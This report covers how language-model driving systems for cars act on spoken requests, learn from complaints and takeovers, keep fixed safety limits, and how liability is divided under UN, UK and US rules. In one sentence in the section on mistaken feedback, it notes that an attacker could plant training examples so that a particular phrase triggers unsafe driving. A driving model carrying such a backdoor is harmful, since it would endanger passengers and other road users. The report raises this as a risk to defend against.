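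The driver behind may also be relying on automation. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 43% of them, the most common situation, a car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or didn't match the data. A taxi that stops unexpectedly in a live lane depends on every following car and driver to notice it.

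Slowing from 30 meters per second at a comfortable 2 meters per second squared takes 15 seconds and 225 meters, which is often enough to signal and reach a shoulder. The taxi should start slowing immediately if traffic allows, so the passenger knows the button worked. It shouldn't stop in a tunnel, on a railroad crossing or in the middle of a junction if it can safely continue past.

When a passenger presses the stop button, the car should stop at once if it is moving at walking pace by the curb, but pull onto the shoulder if it is on a freeway. A taxi leaving the curb at 2 meters per second can stop within a meter, and driving on could drag someone whose coat is caught in the door. A fire on board would justify stopping sooner and in a worse place than an ordinary request would.

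A call for help should be separate from a request to stop. A passenger with chest pain may be better off if the taxi drives to a hospital, and one threatened by somebody on the sidewalk needs it to keep moving. The call should connect the passenger to a remote operator who can see the surroundings and change the destination. If nobody answers, the taxi needs a default, such as driving to a well-lit place where it can stop legally and emergency services can reach it.

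After a requested stop, the taxi should keep the destination and delete any unfinished maneuver. Even if the road is clear, it should wait until the doors are closed and the passenger asks to continue, since the passenger may have one foot on the pavement. If the passenger doesn't respond, a remote operator should check on them before the taxi moves.

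## Learning from corrections and complaints

When someone in a car says "the turning speed was too fast" after a left turn, the comment can only change later driving. The designer has to decide how much of that driving it should change, and for which people.

| What the car does with a correction | What it affects | How much authority the person gains |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only the present maneuver | The rest of this turn | None over later driving, so they must ask again next time |
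| Stores a personal preference | This person's later trips | A standing say in how the car drives them, which they can withdraw |
| Adds an example to a library | Later requests that resemble this one | Indirect influence, because the model can adapt the example or ignore it |
| Helps retrain the model | Every car that gets the new software | Almost none alone, but a habit that many drivers share can change the driving for everyone |

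Mistakes get harder to undo further down the table. A person can delete a stored preference in seconds, but engineers can't easily remove one driver's influence from a retrained network. They would probably have to train it again or go back to the old version.

A supervising driver can correct the car by voice, wheel or pedal, and will usually notice the result in the same car. A passenger in a driverless taxi can only comment, and the next taxi will be a different one, so the taxi company has to store preferences in the passenger's account. The company also learns less from each complaint, because the passenger never demonstrates a better way to take a turn.

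### Saving the programs that people approve

Ma and colleagues' planner builds a library of driving programs, using a storage method from Voyager, an earlier language-model agent. The model writes a program for a person's request, the car runs it, and the person comments on it. If the person is satisfied, the system saves the program. If not, the model receives the comment and its old program and writes a new one.

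In the left-turn example, the first program drove the car at the speed limit. The person said the car should have slowed down a little, so the model rewrote the program to turn at 90% of the limit. The person then said the turn was still too fast, and the model lowered the speed to 70%.

A second language model writes a description of each saved program, and the system converts the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new request arrives, the system finds the three programs whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the planner's prompt. The planner's language model never changes. It may reuse a saved program but doesn't have to, so approving a slow left turn doesn't guarantee that later ones will be slow.

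The saved program may also generalize the correction wrongly. Suppose the speed limit was 30 km/h and the turn had a radius of 15 meters. Sideways acceleration is speed squared divided by radius, so the three versions of the turn produced about 4.6, 3.8 and 2.3 meters per second squared. The person was presumably happy with 2.3, but the program recorded "70% of the limit". On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, it would take a bend of the same radius at 56 km/h. That requires 16 meters per second squared, about twice what ordinary tires can provide on a dry road. A limit on sideways acceleration would have fit the complaint much better.

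### How much did the complaints contribute?

Ma and colleagues collected 50 approved programs on the training routes of a CARLA driving test, using feedback from experienced drivers. They then ran the planner on separate test routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with every infraction.

| Driver | Driving score | Route completed | Penalty factor |
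|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with no examples | 0.0 | 48.7% | 0.00 |
| Planner with three examples | 17.3 | 65.3% | 0.31 |
| Planner with 50 approved programs | 65.4 | 95.1% | 0.68 |
| Roach, trained by reinforcement learning | 63.4 | 100.0% | 0.63 |
| TCP, trained by reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 95.8% | 0.71 |

(Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, rewarding good results.)

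The planner matched two extensively trained drivers using 50 short programs, which is impressive. Its job was also harder, because it followed directions in words, such as "turn right at the next light", while the other two followed a series of coordinates. The simulator gave all three exact information about their surroundings, so none had to recognize a pedestrian in a camera image.

It's much less clear that the complaints caused the increase from 17.3 to 65.4. The weaker version used the same three examples on every test route. They came from a programmer, who had tested them on the training routes. The stronger version also put three programs in the prompt, but it chose the most relevant three out of 50. So the two versions differed in how many situations the library covered and how well the examples suited each request, as well as in whether anyone had complained about earlier drafts.

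A fairer test, which Ma and colleagues did not run, would give the planner 50 programs written by the programmer and retrieved in the same way. They also did not test saving the model's first drafts without the corrections.

*Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving (LLM4AD)* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares the same three kinds of help for several language models in a simpler highway simulator. The results suggest that feedback alone adds less.

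| Share of tasks completed | No examples | Three examples | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.4% | 63.3% | 32.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 35.7% | 71.4% | 45.5% |
| ChatGPT | 40.8% | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.5% | 80.6% | 87.3% |

The two strongest models did about seven or eight percentage points better with feedback than with three fixed examples, while the weaker models did better with the examples. A complaint identifies what was wrong but leaves the model to work out a correct program, whereas an example already contains one. These are old models, and current ones should be much better at turning a complaint into working code. But most of the gain in CARLA probably came from having a larger library of relevant programs. Feedback made that library easy to build, since the people commenting didn't need to know Python.

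### The stopped car 6.8 meters ahead

Ma and colleagues describe a failure in which the person tells a stationary car, "Alright, you can start driving," when another stationary car is 6.8 meters ahead. The model writes a program that keeps the car still if a stopped car is less than 5 meters away and otherwise drives it off at the speed limit, so the car sets off. At an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, it would hit the other car after 2.6 seconds, at about 19 km/h.

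The program checks the distance only once. Ma and colleagues attribute most of their planner's failures to this kind of problem, which occurs because the model is too slow to reconsider at every moment and so writes a plan based on an earlier scene.

A complaint might not fix this. If the person says "you started too close to that car", the model could raise the threshold from 5 to 8 meters, but the program would still fail with a car 9 meters ahead. The person sees only the car's behavior and has no reason to suspect a missing check in the code. A motion planner that keeps monitoring the road would prevent the collision at any threshold.

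A lucky outcome would have been worse for learning. If the car in front had pulled away in time, the person would probably have been satisfied, and the system would have saved the faulty program for reuse.

### Preferences in a real car

Talk2Drive, a system from Purdue University, stored preferences in a real car. *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in a Lexus with a person ready to take over. GPT-4 ran in the cloud and converted each spoken request into a target speed and settings for how the car followed its path. After a trip, the car saved the request, the resulting program and the person's feedback in that person's profile. GPT-4 received this history with the next request.

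The team tested the car on a closed track and in a parking lot, comparing Talk2Drive with a system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left". Drivers didn't know which system they had. On the highway section, drivers who had given a direct command took over in 33% of trials with the keyword system and 7% with Talk2Drive. For mild hints such as "I'm really in a hurry now", the rate fell from 77% to 31%.

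These results mostly show that GPT-4 handles hints better than keyword matching does. The separate test of the memory involved only three drivers, who could ask for speed changes in the parking lot. Their takeover rates fell from 14% to 7%, from 23% to 8%, and from 29% to 18%, but three people are too few to show how well the memory would work for drivers in general.

Percentage reductions can make such results look larger than they are. For direct commands in the parking lot, takeovers fell from 7% to zero, which is a 100% reduction but the smallest improvement in percentage points. An early version of the paper, *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2023), reported a reduction of up to 90.1%, a figure that is not in the later version.

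The best-known figure for this research, a cut in takeovers of up to 76.9%, comes from the Purdue team's next system after Talk2Drive, although Wang, a member of the team, gives it in the abstract of a talk as a result of the group's whole framework. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. A smaller model, which also takes camera images as input, runs inside the car and adjusts six settings of the speed and steering controllers. It influences how briskly the car accelerates and how tightly it follows its path, but conventional software chooses the path.

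Seven people tested this car on a track. For each instruction, they rode once with the model and once with a standard controller. The published percentages exactly fit the counts below, which total five instructions per person in each of three scenarios.

| Type of instruction | Takeovers with the standard controller | Takeovers with the model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 71.4% |
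| Strong hint | 4 of 33 | 2 of 33 | 50.0% |
| Mild hint | 13 of 36 | 3 of 36 | 76.9% |

The 76.9% figure is therefore a difference of ten takeovers, and it covers only the least direct instructions. It suggests that people were happier with a car that adjusted to what they said. But the standard controller kept its default settings throughout, so the comparison is mainly between a car that responded to instructions and one that didn't. The participants weren't told which controller was driving, though a car that ignored a request would have been easy to recognize.

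The figure also doesn't show that the driving became safer. During lane changes, the average time to collision was slightly shorter with the model (2.15 seconds) than with the standard controller (2.44). In the Talk2Drive trials where the car didn't yield at the junction, the average was 0.94 seconds, below the 1.5 seconds that the team treated as safe. A driver in a hurry may be satisfied with a smaller margin. Over the years, drivers might also take over less often because they have stopped watching, which a short trial on a track can't reveal.

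Another three-person test in the on-board study measured the effect of the model's memory. The takeover rate was 44.4% with the standard controller, 24.4% with the model alone and 6.7% with the model and its memory. This is the most direct evidence that stored feedback helps. But these three people seem to have been hard to please, since the seven participants in the main test took over in about 23% of trips with the standard controller. People with less unusual tastes might gain less from a memory.

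### Learning from the wheel and pedals

A driver who takes over also gives feedback by showing the car a better maneuver instead of describing one. The simplest way to use this feedback is to train the model to copy the driver's path.

A model trained only to copy good driving never learns to recover from its own mistakes, so once it drifts toward the edge of the lane, it faces situations missing from its training data and may drift further. DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this by letting the model drive while an expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labeled situations to the training data, train the model again, and repeat.

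People find it awkward to label steering angles for a car they aren't driving. HG-DAgger (2019) instead lets the person take over when they see fit and learns from what they do while in control. Other methods also learn from the decision to intervene. They can penalize what the model was doing before the person took over, or train the model to prefer the person's maneuver to its own.

All these methods work best if the person intervenes at the right time and for a good reason, which drivers often don't do. Someone who brakes at the last moment teaches the model to do the same, and someone who takes over out of nervousness teaches it to avoid a maneuver that was fine.

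Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to correct for this using 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before and after the driver stepped in. Their method first creates alternatives to the recorded path. Some are variations on the paths the model had been considering. Others start the driver's correction earlier. If *p*(*s*) is the car's recorded position *s* seconds from now, the path with the correction moved forward by Δ seconds is

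*p*<sub>Δ</sub>(*s*) = *p*(*s* + Δ) − *p*(Δ)

The subtraction makes the new path begin at the car's current position. If a driver traveling at 10 meters per second swerved around a street cleaner, a shift of two seconds would start the swerve 20 meters sooner. The method tries shifts of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. On a bend, an earlier turn can take the car off the road, so the method also needs the other alternatives.

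A second network then scores the alternatives. It learns to favor paths close to what people drove and to give lower scores to recorded paths that led to a takeover within six seconds. The system replaces a recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if an alternative scores clearly higher. The engineers then use the revised recordings to retrain the part of the driving model that plans and selects paths.

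The team tested the result in a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from other takeovers.

| Scenarios passed | Original model | Copying the drivers | Corrected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 587 scenarios | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| Left turns across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Another car cutting in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |

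Copying the drivers cut the number of failures from 171 to 145, and correcting their paths cut it to 108. Takeovers are therefore useful even when the model simply imitates them, but more than half of the improvement came from correcting the drivers' mistakes. The method also worked better when it kept most of the drivers' paths. It replaced about 34% of the recorded paths in the six-second window, and a version that replaced 78% passed fewer scenarios.

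The other vehicles in these tests followed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. The tests mainly checked for collisions and invalid paths, so a car that safely missed its turn might still have passed, even though navigation was the reason for 36% of the takeovers.

Language models can learn from words about a takeover as well as from the driving. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TakeVLA, which retrains a vision-language-action model on takeovers and on the second before each one. Nobody has intervened yet in that second, so there is no correct steering to copy. The training data instead supplies a sentence the model should have produced, such as a warning to stop now to avoid a collision. The model then practices in reconstructed scenes. In CARLA, its driving score was 4.93 points higher than SimLingo's, and its average time to collision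 was 11.76% longer.

The "expert" who took over in that study was a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic. Real drivers panic and get distracted, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what takeovers can teach than a forecast for real drivers. But real drivers can also explain why they took over, which the program's steering couldn't show. If the car waits until the road is quiet and asks "Was I too close to the truck?", a one-word answer could show whether the problem was the distance, the route or the driver's nerves.

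The recordings also have to show who was driving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, recommends separating the recordings from before, during and after a takeover, and storing them with the takeover's cause, the action the machine proposed and the action that followed. Otherwise a trip that a driver rescued could enter the training data as a success for the car. *Physical AI* also warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean improvement if failures increase.

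### When feedback teaches the wrong thing

Some feedback is mistaken. Ma and colleagues found that people sometimes misled the planner with incorrect comments, which could have endangered other road users, and this is one reason they limited their work to simulation. A passenger looking at a phone might complain that the car "stopped for nothing" because they didn't see the cyclist it was waiting for. If the car learns from this to wait less, it will drive less carefully for the next passenger. Before storing such a complaint, the car should check it against its own record of the scene.

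Speech recognition errors can distort a valid complaint. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran Talk2Drive's software with several newer models and its memory switched off. In one run, the system transcribed "You drive too aggressively" as "drive too aggressively", which turned a complaint into an order, though the model still chose to adjust the speed. In another, it transcribed a request to slow down and move right as an empty string, and the model chose a lane change to the left. If the memory had been on and the driver had then said "wrong lane", the system would have attached that complaint to a blank request.

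Reckless preferences are harder to catch because no single comment has to be reckless. Suppose a car follows others at a gap of 2 seconds, and its owner says "you're too far back" once a week. If the car shortens the gap by 10% each time, it will follow at 0.96 seconds after seven weeks. Each step is small and has the owner's approval, so the car has to judge the total change as well as the latest step.

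Retraining can spread such habits to people who never asked for them. Ma and colleagues warn that feedback from a narrow group of similar drivers can skew a model's behavior for everyone else. If most of the people who complain find the car too slow, the retrained car will be too fast for the majority who said nothing. In their overview of the Purdue systems, Cui and colleagues point out that an attacker could also plant training examples that make a particular phrase trigger unsafe driving.

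Talk2Drive keeps a separate profile for each person who uses the car, and when someone has reacted differently to similar commands, the latest reaction takes priority. This lets the car adapt quickly, but one comment from a driver with a migraine could outweigh months of earlier feedback. It would be better for the car to apply an unusual comment only to that trip and ask before making the change permanent.

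Separate profiles also aren't enough when two people travel together. If the driver likes brisk cornering and the passenger gets carsick, the car should use the gentler setting while both are aboard, without changing the driver's profile. If it can't tell who is speaking, it should use its standard settings. Profiles should also be private. One of the sample entries in Talk2Drive's memory begins "I'm on my way to the urgent care", and the next person to borrow the car has no right to know that.

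Approval after a lucky maneuver may be the most dangerous case, because everything appears to have gone well. Suppose a merging program causes a collision once in 1,000 uses, and the person approves it after one smooth merge. The program has a 95% chance of completing 50 merges without a collision (0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.95). It would take about 3,000 merges without a collision to be 95% confident that the risk was below one in 1,000.

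A person's approval is therefore good evidence about comfort but almost no evidence about rare dangers. Before adding an approved program to a library, the system should run it in simulation with small changes to the scene. A single run in which the other car stayed put would have revealed the danger in the program that drove toward a stopped car.

### What feedback may never change

Cui and colleagues note that a car that builds up a personal profile needs clear limits on which parts of its driving a person may change. Speed below the limit, the firmness of braking and acceleration, the preferred lane and extra following distance are all reasonable things to learn. The following should stay fixed, however often someone complains or takes over:

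- **Emergency braking and collision avoidance.** Feedback may not make them act later or more weakly.
- **Traffic law and road closures.** A driver who regularly speeds by hand must not end up with a car that speeds by itself.
- **Space for people outside the car.** The distance to cyclists and pedestrians may grow but never shrink below the standard, because they have no say in the owner's preferences.
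- **The checks before a maneuver.** A driver who is tired of waiting for gaps can't teach the car to accept unsafe ones.
- **Attention monitoring and the driver's override.** The car may not learn to warn less often, or to resist someone who frequently brakes.
- **Who may instruct the car.** Repeated requests from a child don't earn the child more authority.

Conventional software should enforce these limits, since a language model that receives them only as instructions may ignore them. Talk2Drive does part of this by refusing to run any program with a target speed above the limit. But that leaves a driver who asks to hurry with no response at all. For preferences that are just numbers, it's more useful to move the value to the nearest permitted one:

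*v*<sub>used</sub> = min(*v*<sub>max</sub>, max(*v*<sub>min</sub>, *v*<sub>learned</sub>))

Suppose a driver has taught the car to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, and the permitted range is 1.3 to 4 seconds on a dry road and 2.5 to 5 in heavy rain. The car keeps that gap when the road is dry, widens it to 2.5 seconds in heavy rain, and returns to 1.5 afterward. The range needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because a driver could also teach the car to crawl along a freeway.

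Settings that are each within their limits can still be dangerous in combination. A car that follows at the shortest permitted gap, brakes as gently as permitted and drives at the speed limit might be unable to stop in time. The software therefore has to check the resulting maneuver as well as each setting. In *Towards Human-Centric Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses the person's request and a memory of similar scenes to recommend a lane. A faster driving policy can delay or override the recommendation, and a final check blocks any action that is unsafe at the current distances and speeds. The team tested this only in simulation, but putting the check last is right because it then applies to whatever the car has learned as well as to new requests.

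The person should also know what the car has learned. After the second complaint about a left turn, the car could say "I'll take turns more slowly for you from now on. Is that right?" A supervising driver can answer when the road is quiet, and a taxi passenger can answer at the end of the ride. If nobody answers, the car can keep a more cautious setting for the rest of the trip, but it shouldn't store a less cautious one.

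## Settling who is legally responsible

Suppose someone on a highway says "overtake that truck", and the car moves into the left lane and hits a car coming up from behind. The crash raises three legal questions: whether anyone committed an offense, who pays the injured people, and whether the maker has to fix or withdraw the system. The law can hold different parties responsible on each question, so a driver may get a fine while the carmaker pays part of the damages.

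| Who said "overtake that truck" | Who was driving, in law | Who probably answers for the crash |
|---|---|---|
| A supervising driver | The speaker | The speaker, with the carmaker sharing the damages if a defect contributed |
| A driver whom the law lets look away | The automated system | The carmaker or an insurer, unless the speaker had taken over or ignored a request to do so |
| A passenger in a driverless taxi | The automated system | The taxi company, and possibly the maker of the system |

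None of the newer rules on automated cars appears to mention spoken requests for maneuvers, so a court would have to apply wording written with buttons and turn signals in mind.

### What was in force at the end of 2026

| Rules | What they cover | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping that lets the driver look away | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance that a person supervises | In force since September 2024 |
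| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems, including driverless ones | Not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving cars and the people in them | Main provisions not in force at the last official update, in June |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles | In force |
| US federal guidance | Automated driving systems | Voluntary, and under revision |

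The UN regulations set out what a car must be able to do before a maker can sell it in places that apply them, which include the EU, the UK and Japan but not the United States or China. The regulations don't determine who pays after a crash, though a breach would be strong evidence against the maker.

Regulation 185 is easy to mistake for current law. The UN's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. But a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. A parallel text exists for countries such as the United States. It has no force there until the government writes it into domestic rules, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. (NHTSA is the National Highway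 Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator.)

### When the speaker is supervising

A supervising driver has the weakest grounds for blaming the car. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a system that starts a maneuver by itself must be designed to follow national traffic rules. If the driver starts the maneuver, the system only assists and doesn't have to ensure that the maneuver is legal. The driver remains responsible in both cases. So a driver who orders an overtake may get less help obeying traffic law than one who lets the car decide.

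An order from the driver doesn't excuse a badly designed car, though. The system may start the maneuver only if it is safe, the driver isn't detected to be disengaged, and no risk of collision shows up in the car's path. The regulation also limits how much a lane change may inconvenience a car approaching from behind. That car must not have to brake harder than 3 meters per second squared to stay at least one second's travel away. If the overtaking car holds its speed *v* and the other approaches at *v*<sub>r</sub>, the smallest permitted gap in meters is

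*d* = (*v*<sub>r</sub> − *v*)·*A* + (*v*<sub>r</sub> − *v*)² / (2 × 3) + *v* × 1

Here *A* is the time before the approaching driver starts to brake. It is 0.4 seconds if the approaching car was in view for at least a second while the overtaking car drifted toward the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise.

If the overtaking car is traveling at 25 meters per second and the other car at 33, the gap must be at least 39 meters in the first case and 47 in the second. If the recorded gap was 30 meters, the overtaking car should not have started the lane change whatever the driver said, and the driver has a good argument that the maker shares the blame. That argument is much weaker if the gap was 60 meters and the other car then sped up.

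On a road with one lane each way, the car should refuse. Regulation 171 bars the system from changing lanes into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, or crossing into one to pass traffic that is moving at an appropriate speed.

The regulation requires the driver to command the maneuver "explicitly" but doesn't specify how. "Overtake that truck" would probably count, while "this truck is driving me mad" probably wouldn't. If the car asks "Still want to pass the truck?" and the driver says yes, stricter rules apply because the car has proposed the maneuver. The car must give at least a visual signal as well as the spoken question, and it may not propose crossing a line that traffic isn't allowed to cross.

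The argument for holding the driver responsible is that the driver can stop the overtake. Under Regulation 171, the driver must be able to override the system by steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, and to override its speed control by braking harder than the system does. The car must also monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and must begin slowing to a stop no later than about 18 seconds after the driver looked away. At 25 meters per second, the car travels 125 meters before the first warning is due, so a driver's carelessness can cause the crash even if the car has followed every monitoring rule.

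Later versions of the regulation make it less clear who started the overtake. An amendment proposed in December 2024 and since adopted lets approved systems begin maneuvers themselves (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). Another, sent for a vote in June 2026, would extend this beyond highways. ETSC, a European road safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that cars could then overtake without the driver's confirmation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's delegate worried that such systems would come too close to automated driving. The worry seems justified, since the driver would be just as responsible for a decision the car made alone.

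### When the driver may look away

Regulation 157 covers a narrower kind of car, which SAE International would place at Level 3. The system drives on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists, at up to 130 km/h under the regulation's current version, and may change lanes. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must stop the car. It may also weaken or ignore the driver's steering if that steering would cause an imminent collision, which Regulation 171 doesn't provide for.

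When a driver in such a car says "overtake that truck", overtaking is still the system's task. National law determines whether the driver can still be prosecuted. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the clearest attempt to settle that question.

The UK Act creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, which is a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorized self-driving feature is on. With some exceptions, a user-in-charge commits no offense arising from the way the car is driven. The protection doesn't cover careless driving after the person takes over, or matters such as their fitness and qualifications to drive.

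The word "controlling" is hard to apply to our case. The Act takes it to mean control of the vehicle's motion, so a prosecutor could argue that a person who orders an overtake is controlling the motion and loses the protection. The better reading is probably that the equipment is still in control as long as it decides whether to carry out the request. The same condition keeps the speaker a passenger under SAE International's standard. A maker that wants its customers protected therefore has a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to have the car decide whether to carry out each request.

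Responsibility for how the car drives shifts to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer, which must make sure the car keeps driving safely and legally. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw the car's authorization if the car commits a single traffic offense. If the car needs the person to take over, it must give them enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope if they don't respond.

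Injured people don't have to wait for legal responsibility to be settled. Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### When the speaker is a passenger

A taxi passenger who says "overtake that truck" can't brake or steer, so there is little reason to treat the request as driving. In the UK scheme, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on a journey without a user-in-charge, while the self-driving entity is responsible for the driving. The government still has to write many of the regulations that will divide liability, according to *Automated Vehicles Act* by the British law firm Shoosmiths.

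Regulation 185 would lead to a similar result. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the automated system must perform the whole driving task, which excludes choosing the destination and route, as in SAE International's standard. Overtaking is part of the driving task, so the system should be responsible for it even if the passenger suggested it.

The UN working groups have given more thought to instructions from outside the car than to those from inside. Under guidance proposed in 2026 and summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an automated system would need a strategy for detecting and responding to police officers and other road-safety agents who tell it to pull over or give way.

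California's vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Read literally, this could include a passenger who taps "start ride", but a court would more likely hold the company with the permit responsible. Since July 2026, police have been able to send manufacturers notices of traffic violations by their driverless cars.

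Liability rules in China have varied by place. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the driver liable if there is one. If a fully driverless car is at fault, its owner or manager pays, and can then recover the money from the maker if a defect caused the crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national rule on automated driving builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

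A passenger could still be liable in unusual cases, such as when they grab a control or lie about an emergency. But a taxi company shouldn't be able to escape liability through a clause in its terms of service that makes passengers responsible for maneuvers they requested, because the company chose which requests its car would accept.

### How a jury split the blame

The best-known US case shows how a court may divide fault between a supervising driver and a carmaker, although it involved no spoken request. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending to look for a dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla argued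 that he alone was to blame.

In August 2025 a Miami jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by the defense law firm WSHB, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

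In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, since the jury found the driver primarily responsible. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes business groups' broader objection that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

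If the court removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would owe about 82% less, but a jury could still divide fault between a driver and a carmaker. If the court accepted the Chamber's argument, an injured person would find it harder to claim that a car should have checked the driver's gaze before obeying a spoken order to overtake, because hardly any car does this yet.

A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again, Electrek reports. The state attorney general's office has made overlapping arguments in the appeal.

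One verdict doesn't bind other juries, and McGee's conduct was unusually bad. Another jury might well assign a smaller share of the blame to a driver who was watching the road and asked for an ordinary overtake.

### What the US regulator is investigating

NHTSA decides whether a vehicle has a safety defect, while state law and the courts determine who pays. Two NHTSA investigations of Tesla's supervised system are relevant to the overtake.

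The first investigation began in October 2025 and covered 2.88 million Teslas. NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). Some reports described cars running red lights, and others described cars changing lanes into the wrong direction of traffic. If NHTSA found that the Full Self-Driving software tends to make such lane changes, that would help a driver whose requested overtake ended in the oncoming lane.

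The other investigation concerns poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars after nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether the cars detect when glare or dust blinds their cameras, and whether they warn the driver. If the car in our case couldn't detect what was behind it and accepted the request anyway, the driver would have had no reason to expect the crash.

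NHTSA has also started looking at driverless cars. In October 2026 it opened a review of claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (AutoSpies, *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*, 2026). If a Cybercab speeds, nobody inside it could share the blame.

Investigations can also favor the maker. On December 4, 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall some 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration, concluding that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal (Teslarati, *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*). In July, federal investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

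### Should responsibility follow control?

Many people would say that a person should answer for a crash only if they could have prevented it. Philosophers have developed this idea as "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that such control requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. It also requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its behavior.

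In our case, the driver wanted to get past the truck without forcing anyone off the road. A car that responded only to the word "overtake" would fail the first condition. The second condition might apply to an engineer who knew the rear camera could miss a fast car, rather than to the driver, who had no way of knowing.

Responsibility also depends on how much time the driver had to react. Suppose the cars touch 0.8 seconds after the driver's car begins to drift left. In real cars, drivers take an average of 1.14 seconds to take over after a request, and this driver got no request. The steering wheel gave the driver the legal power to stop the lane change, but there was too little time to use it. If the drift had lasted four seconds with the other car visible in the mirror, the driver could fairly take much of the blame.

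This test can leave nobody responsible. For example, the passenger may have had no controls, the remote operator may have been watching another car, and the engineers may have been unable to foresee the particular mix of traffic and wording. This is a serious problem if responsibility means personal blame, but a much less serious one for compensation. The law can make an insurer or company pay without proof that any individual did wrong, as Britain's 2018 law does.

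The opposite objection is that the human is blamed for the machine's failures. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

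A flat rule that the driver is always responsible is easy to understand and gives people a reason to watch the road. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators haven't confirmed this. The highway patrol responded that driver assistance doesn't relieve drivers of responsibility, and few people would want being asleep to become a legal defense.

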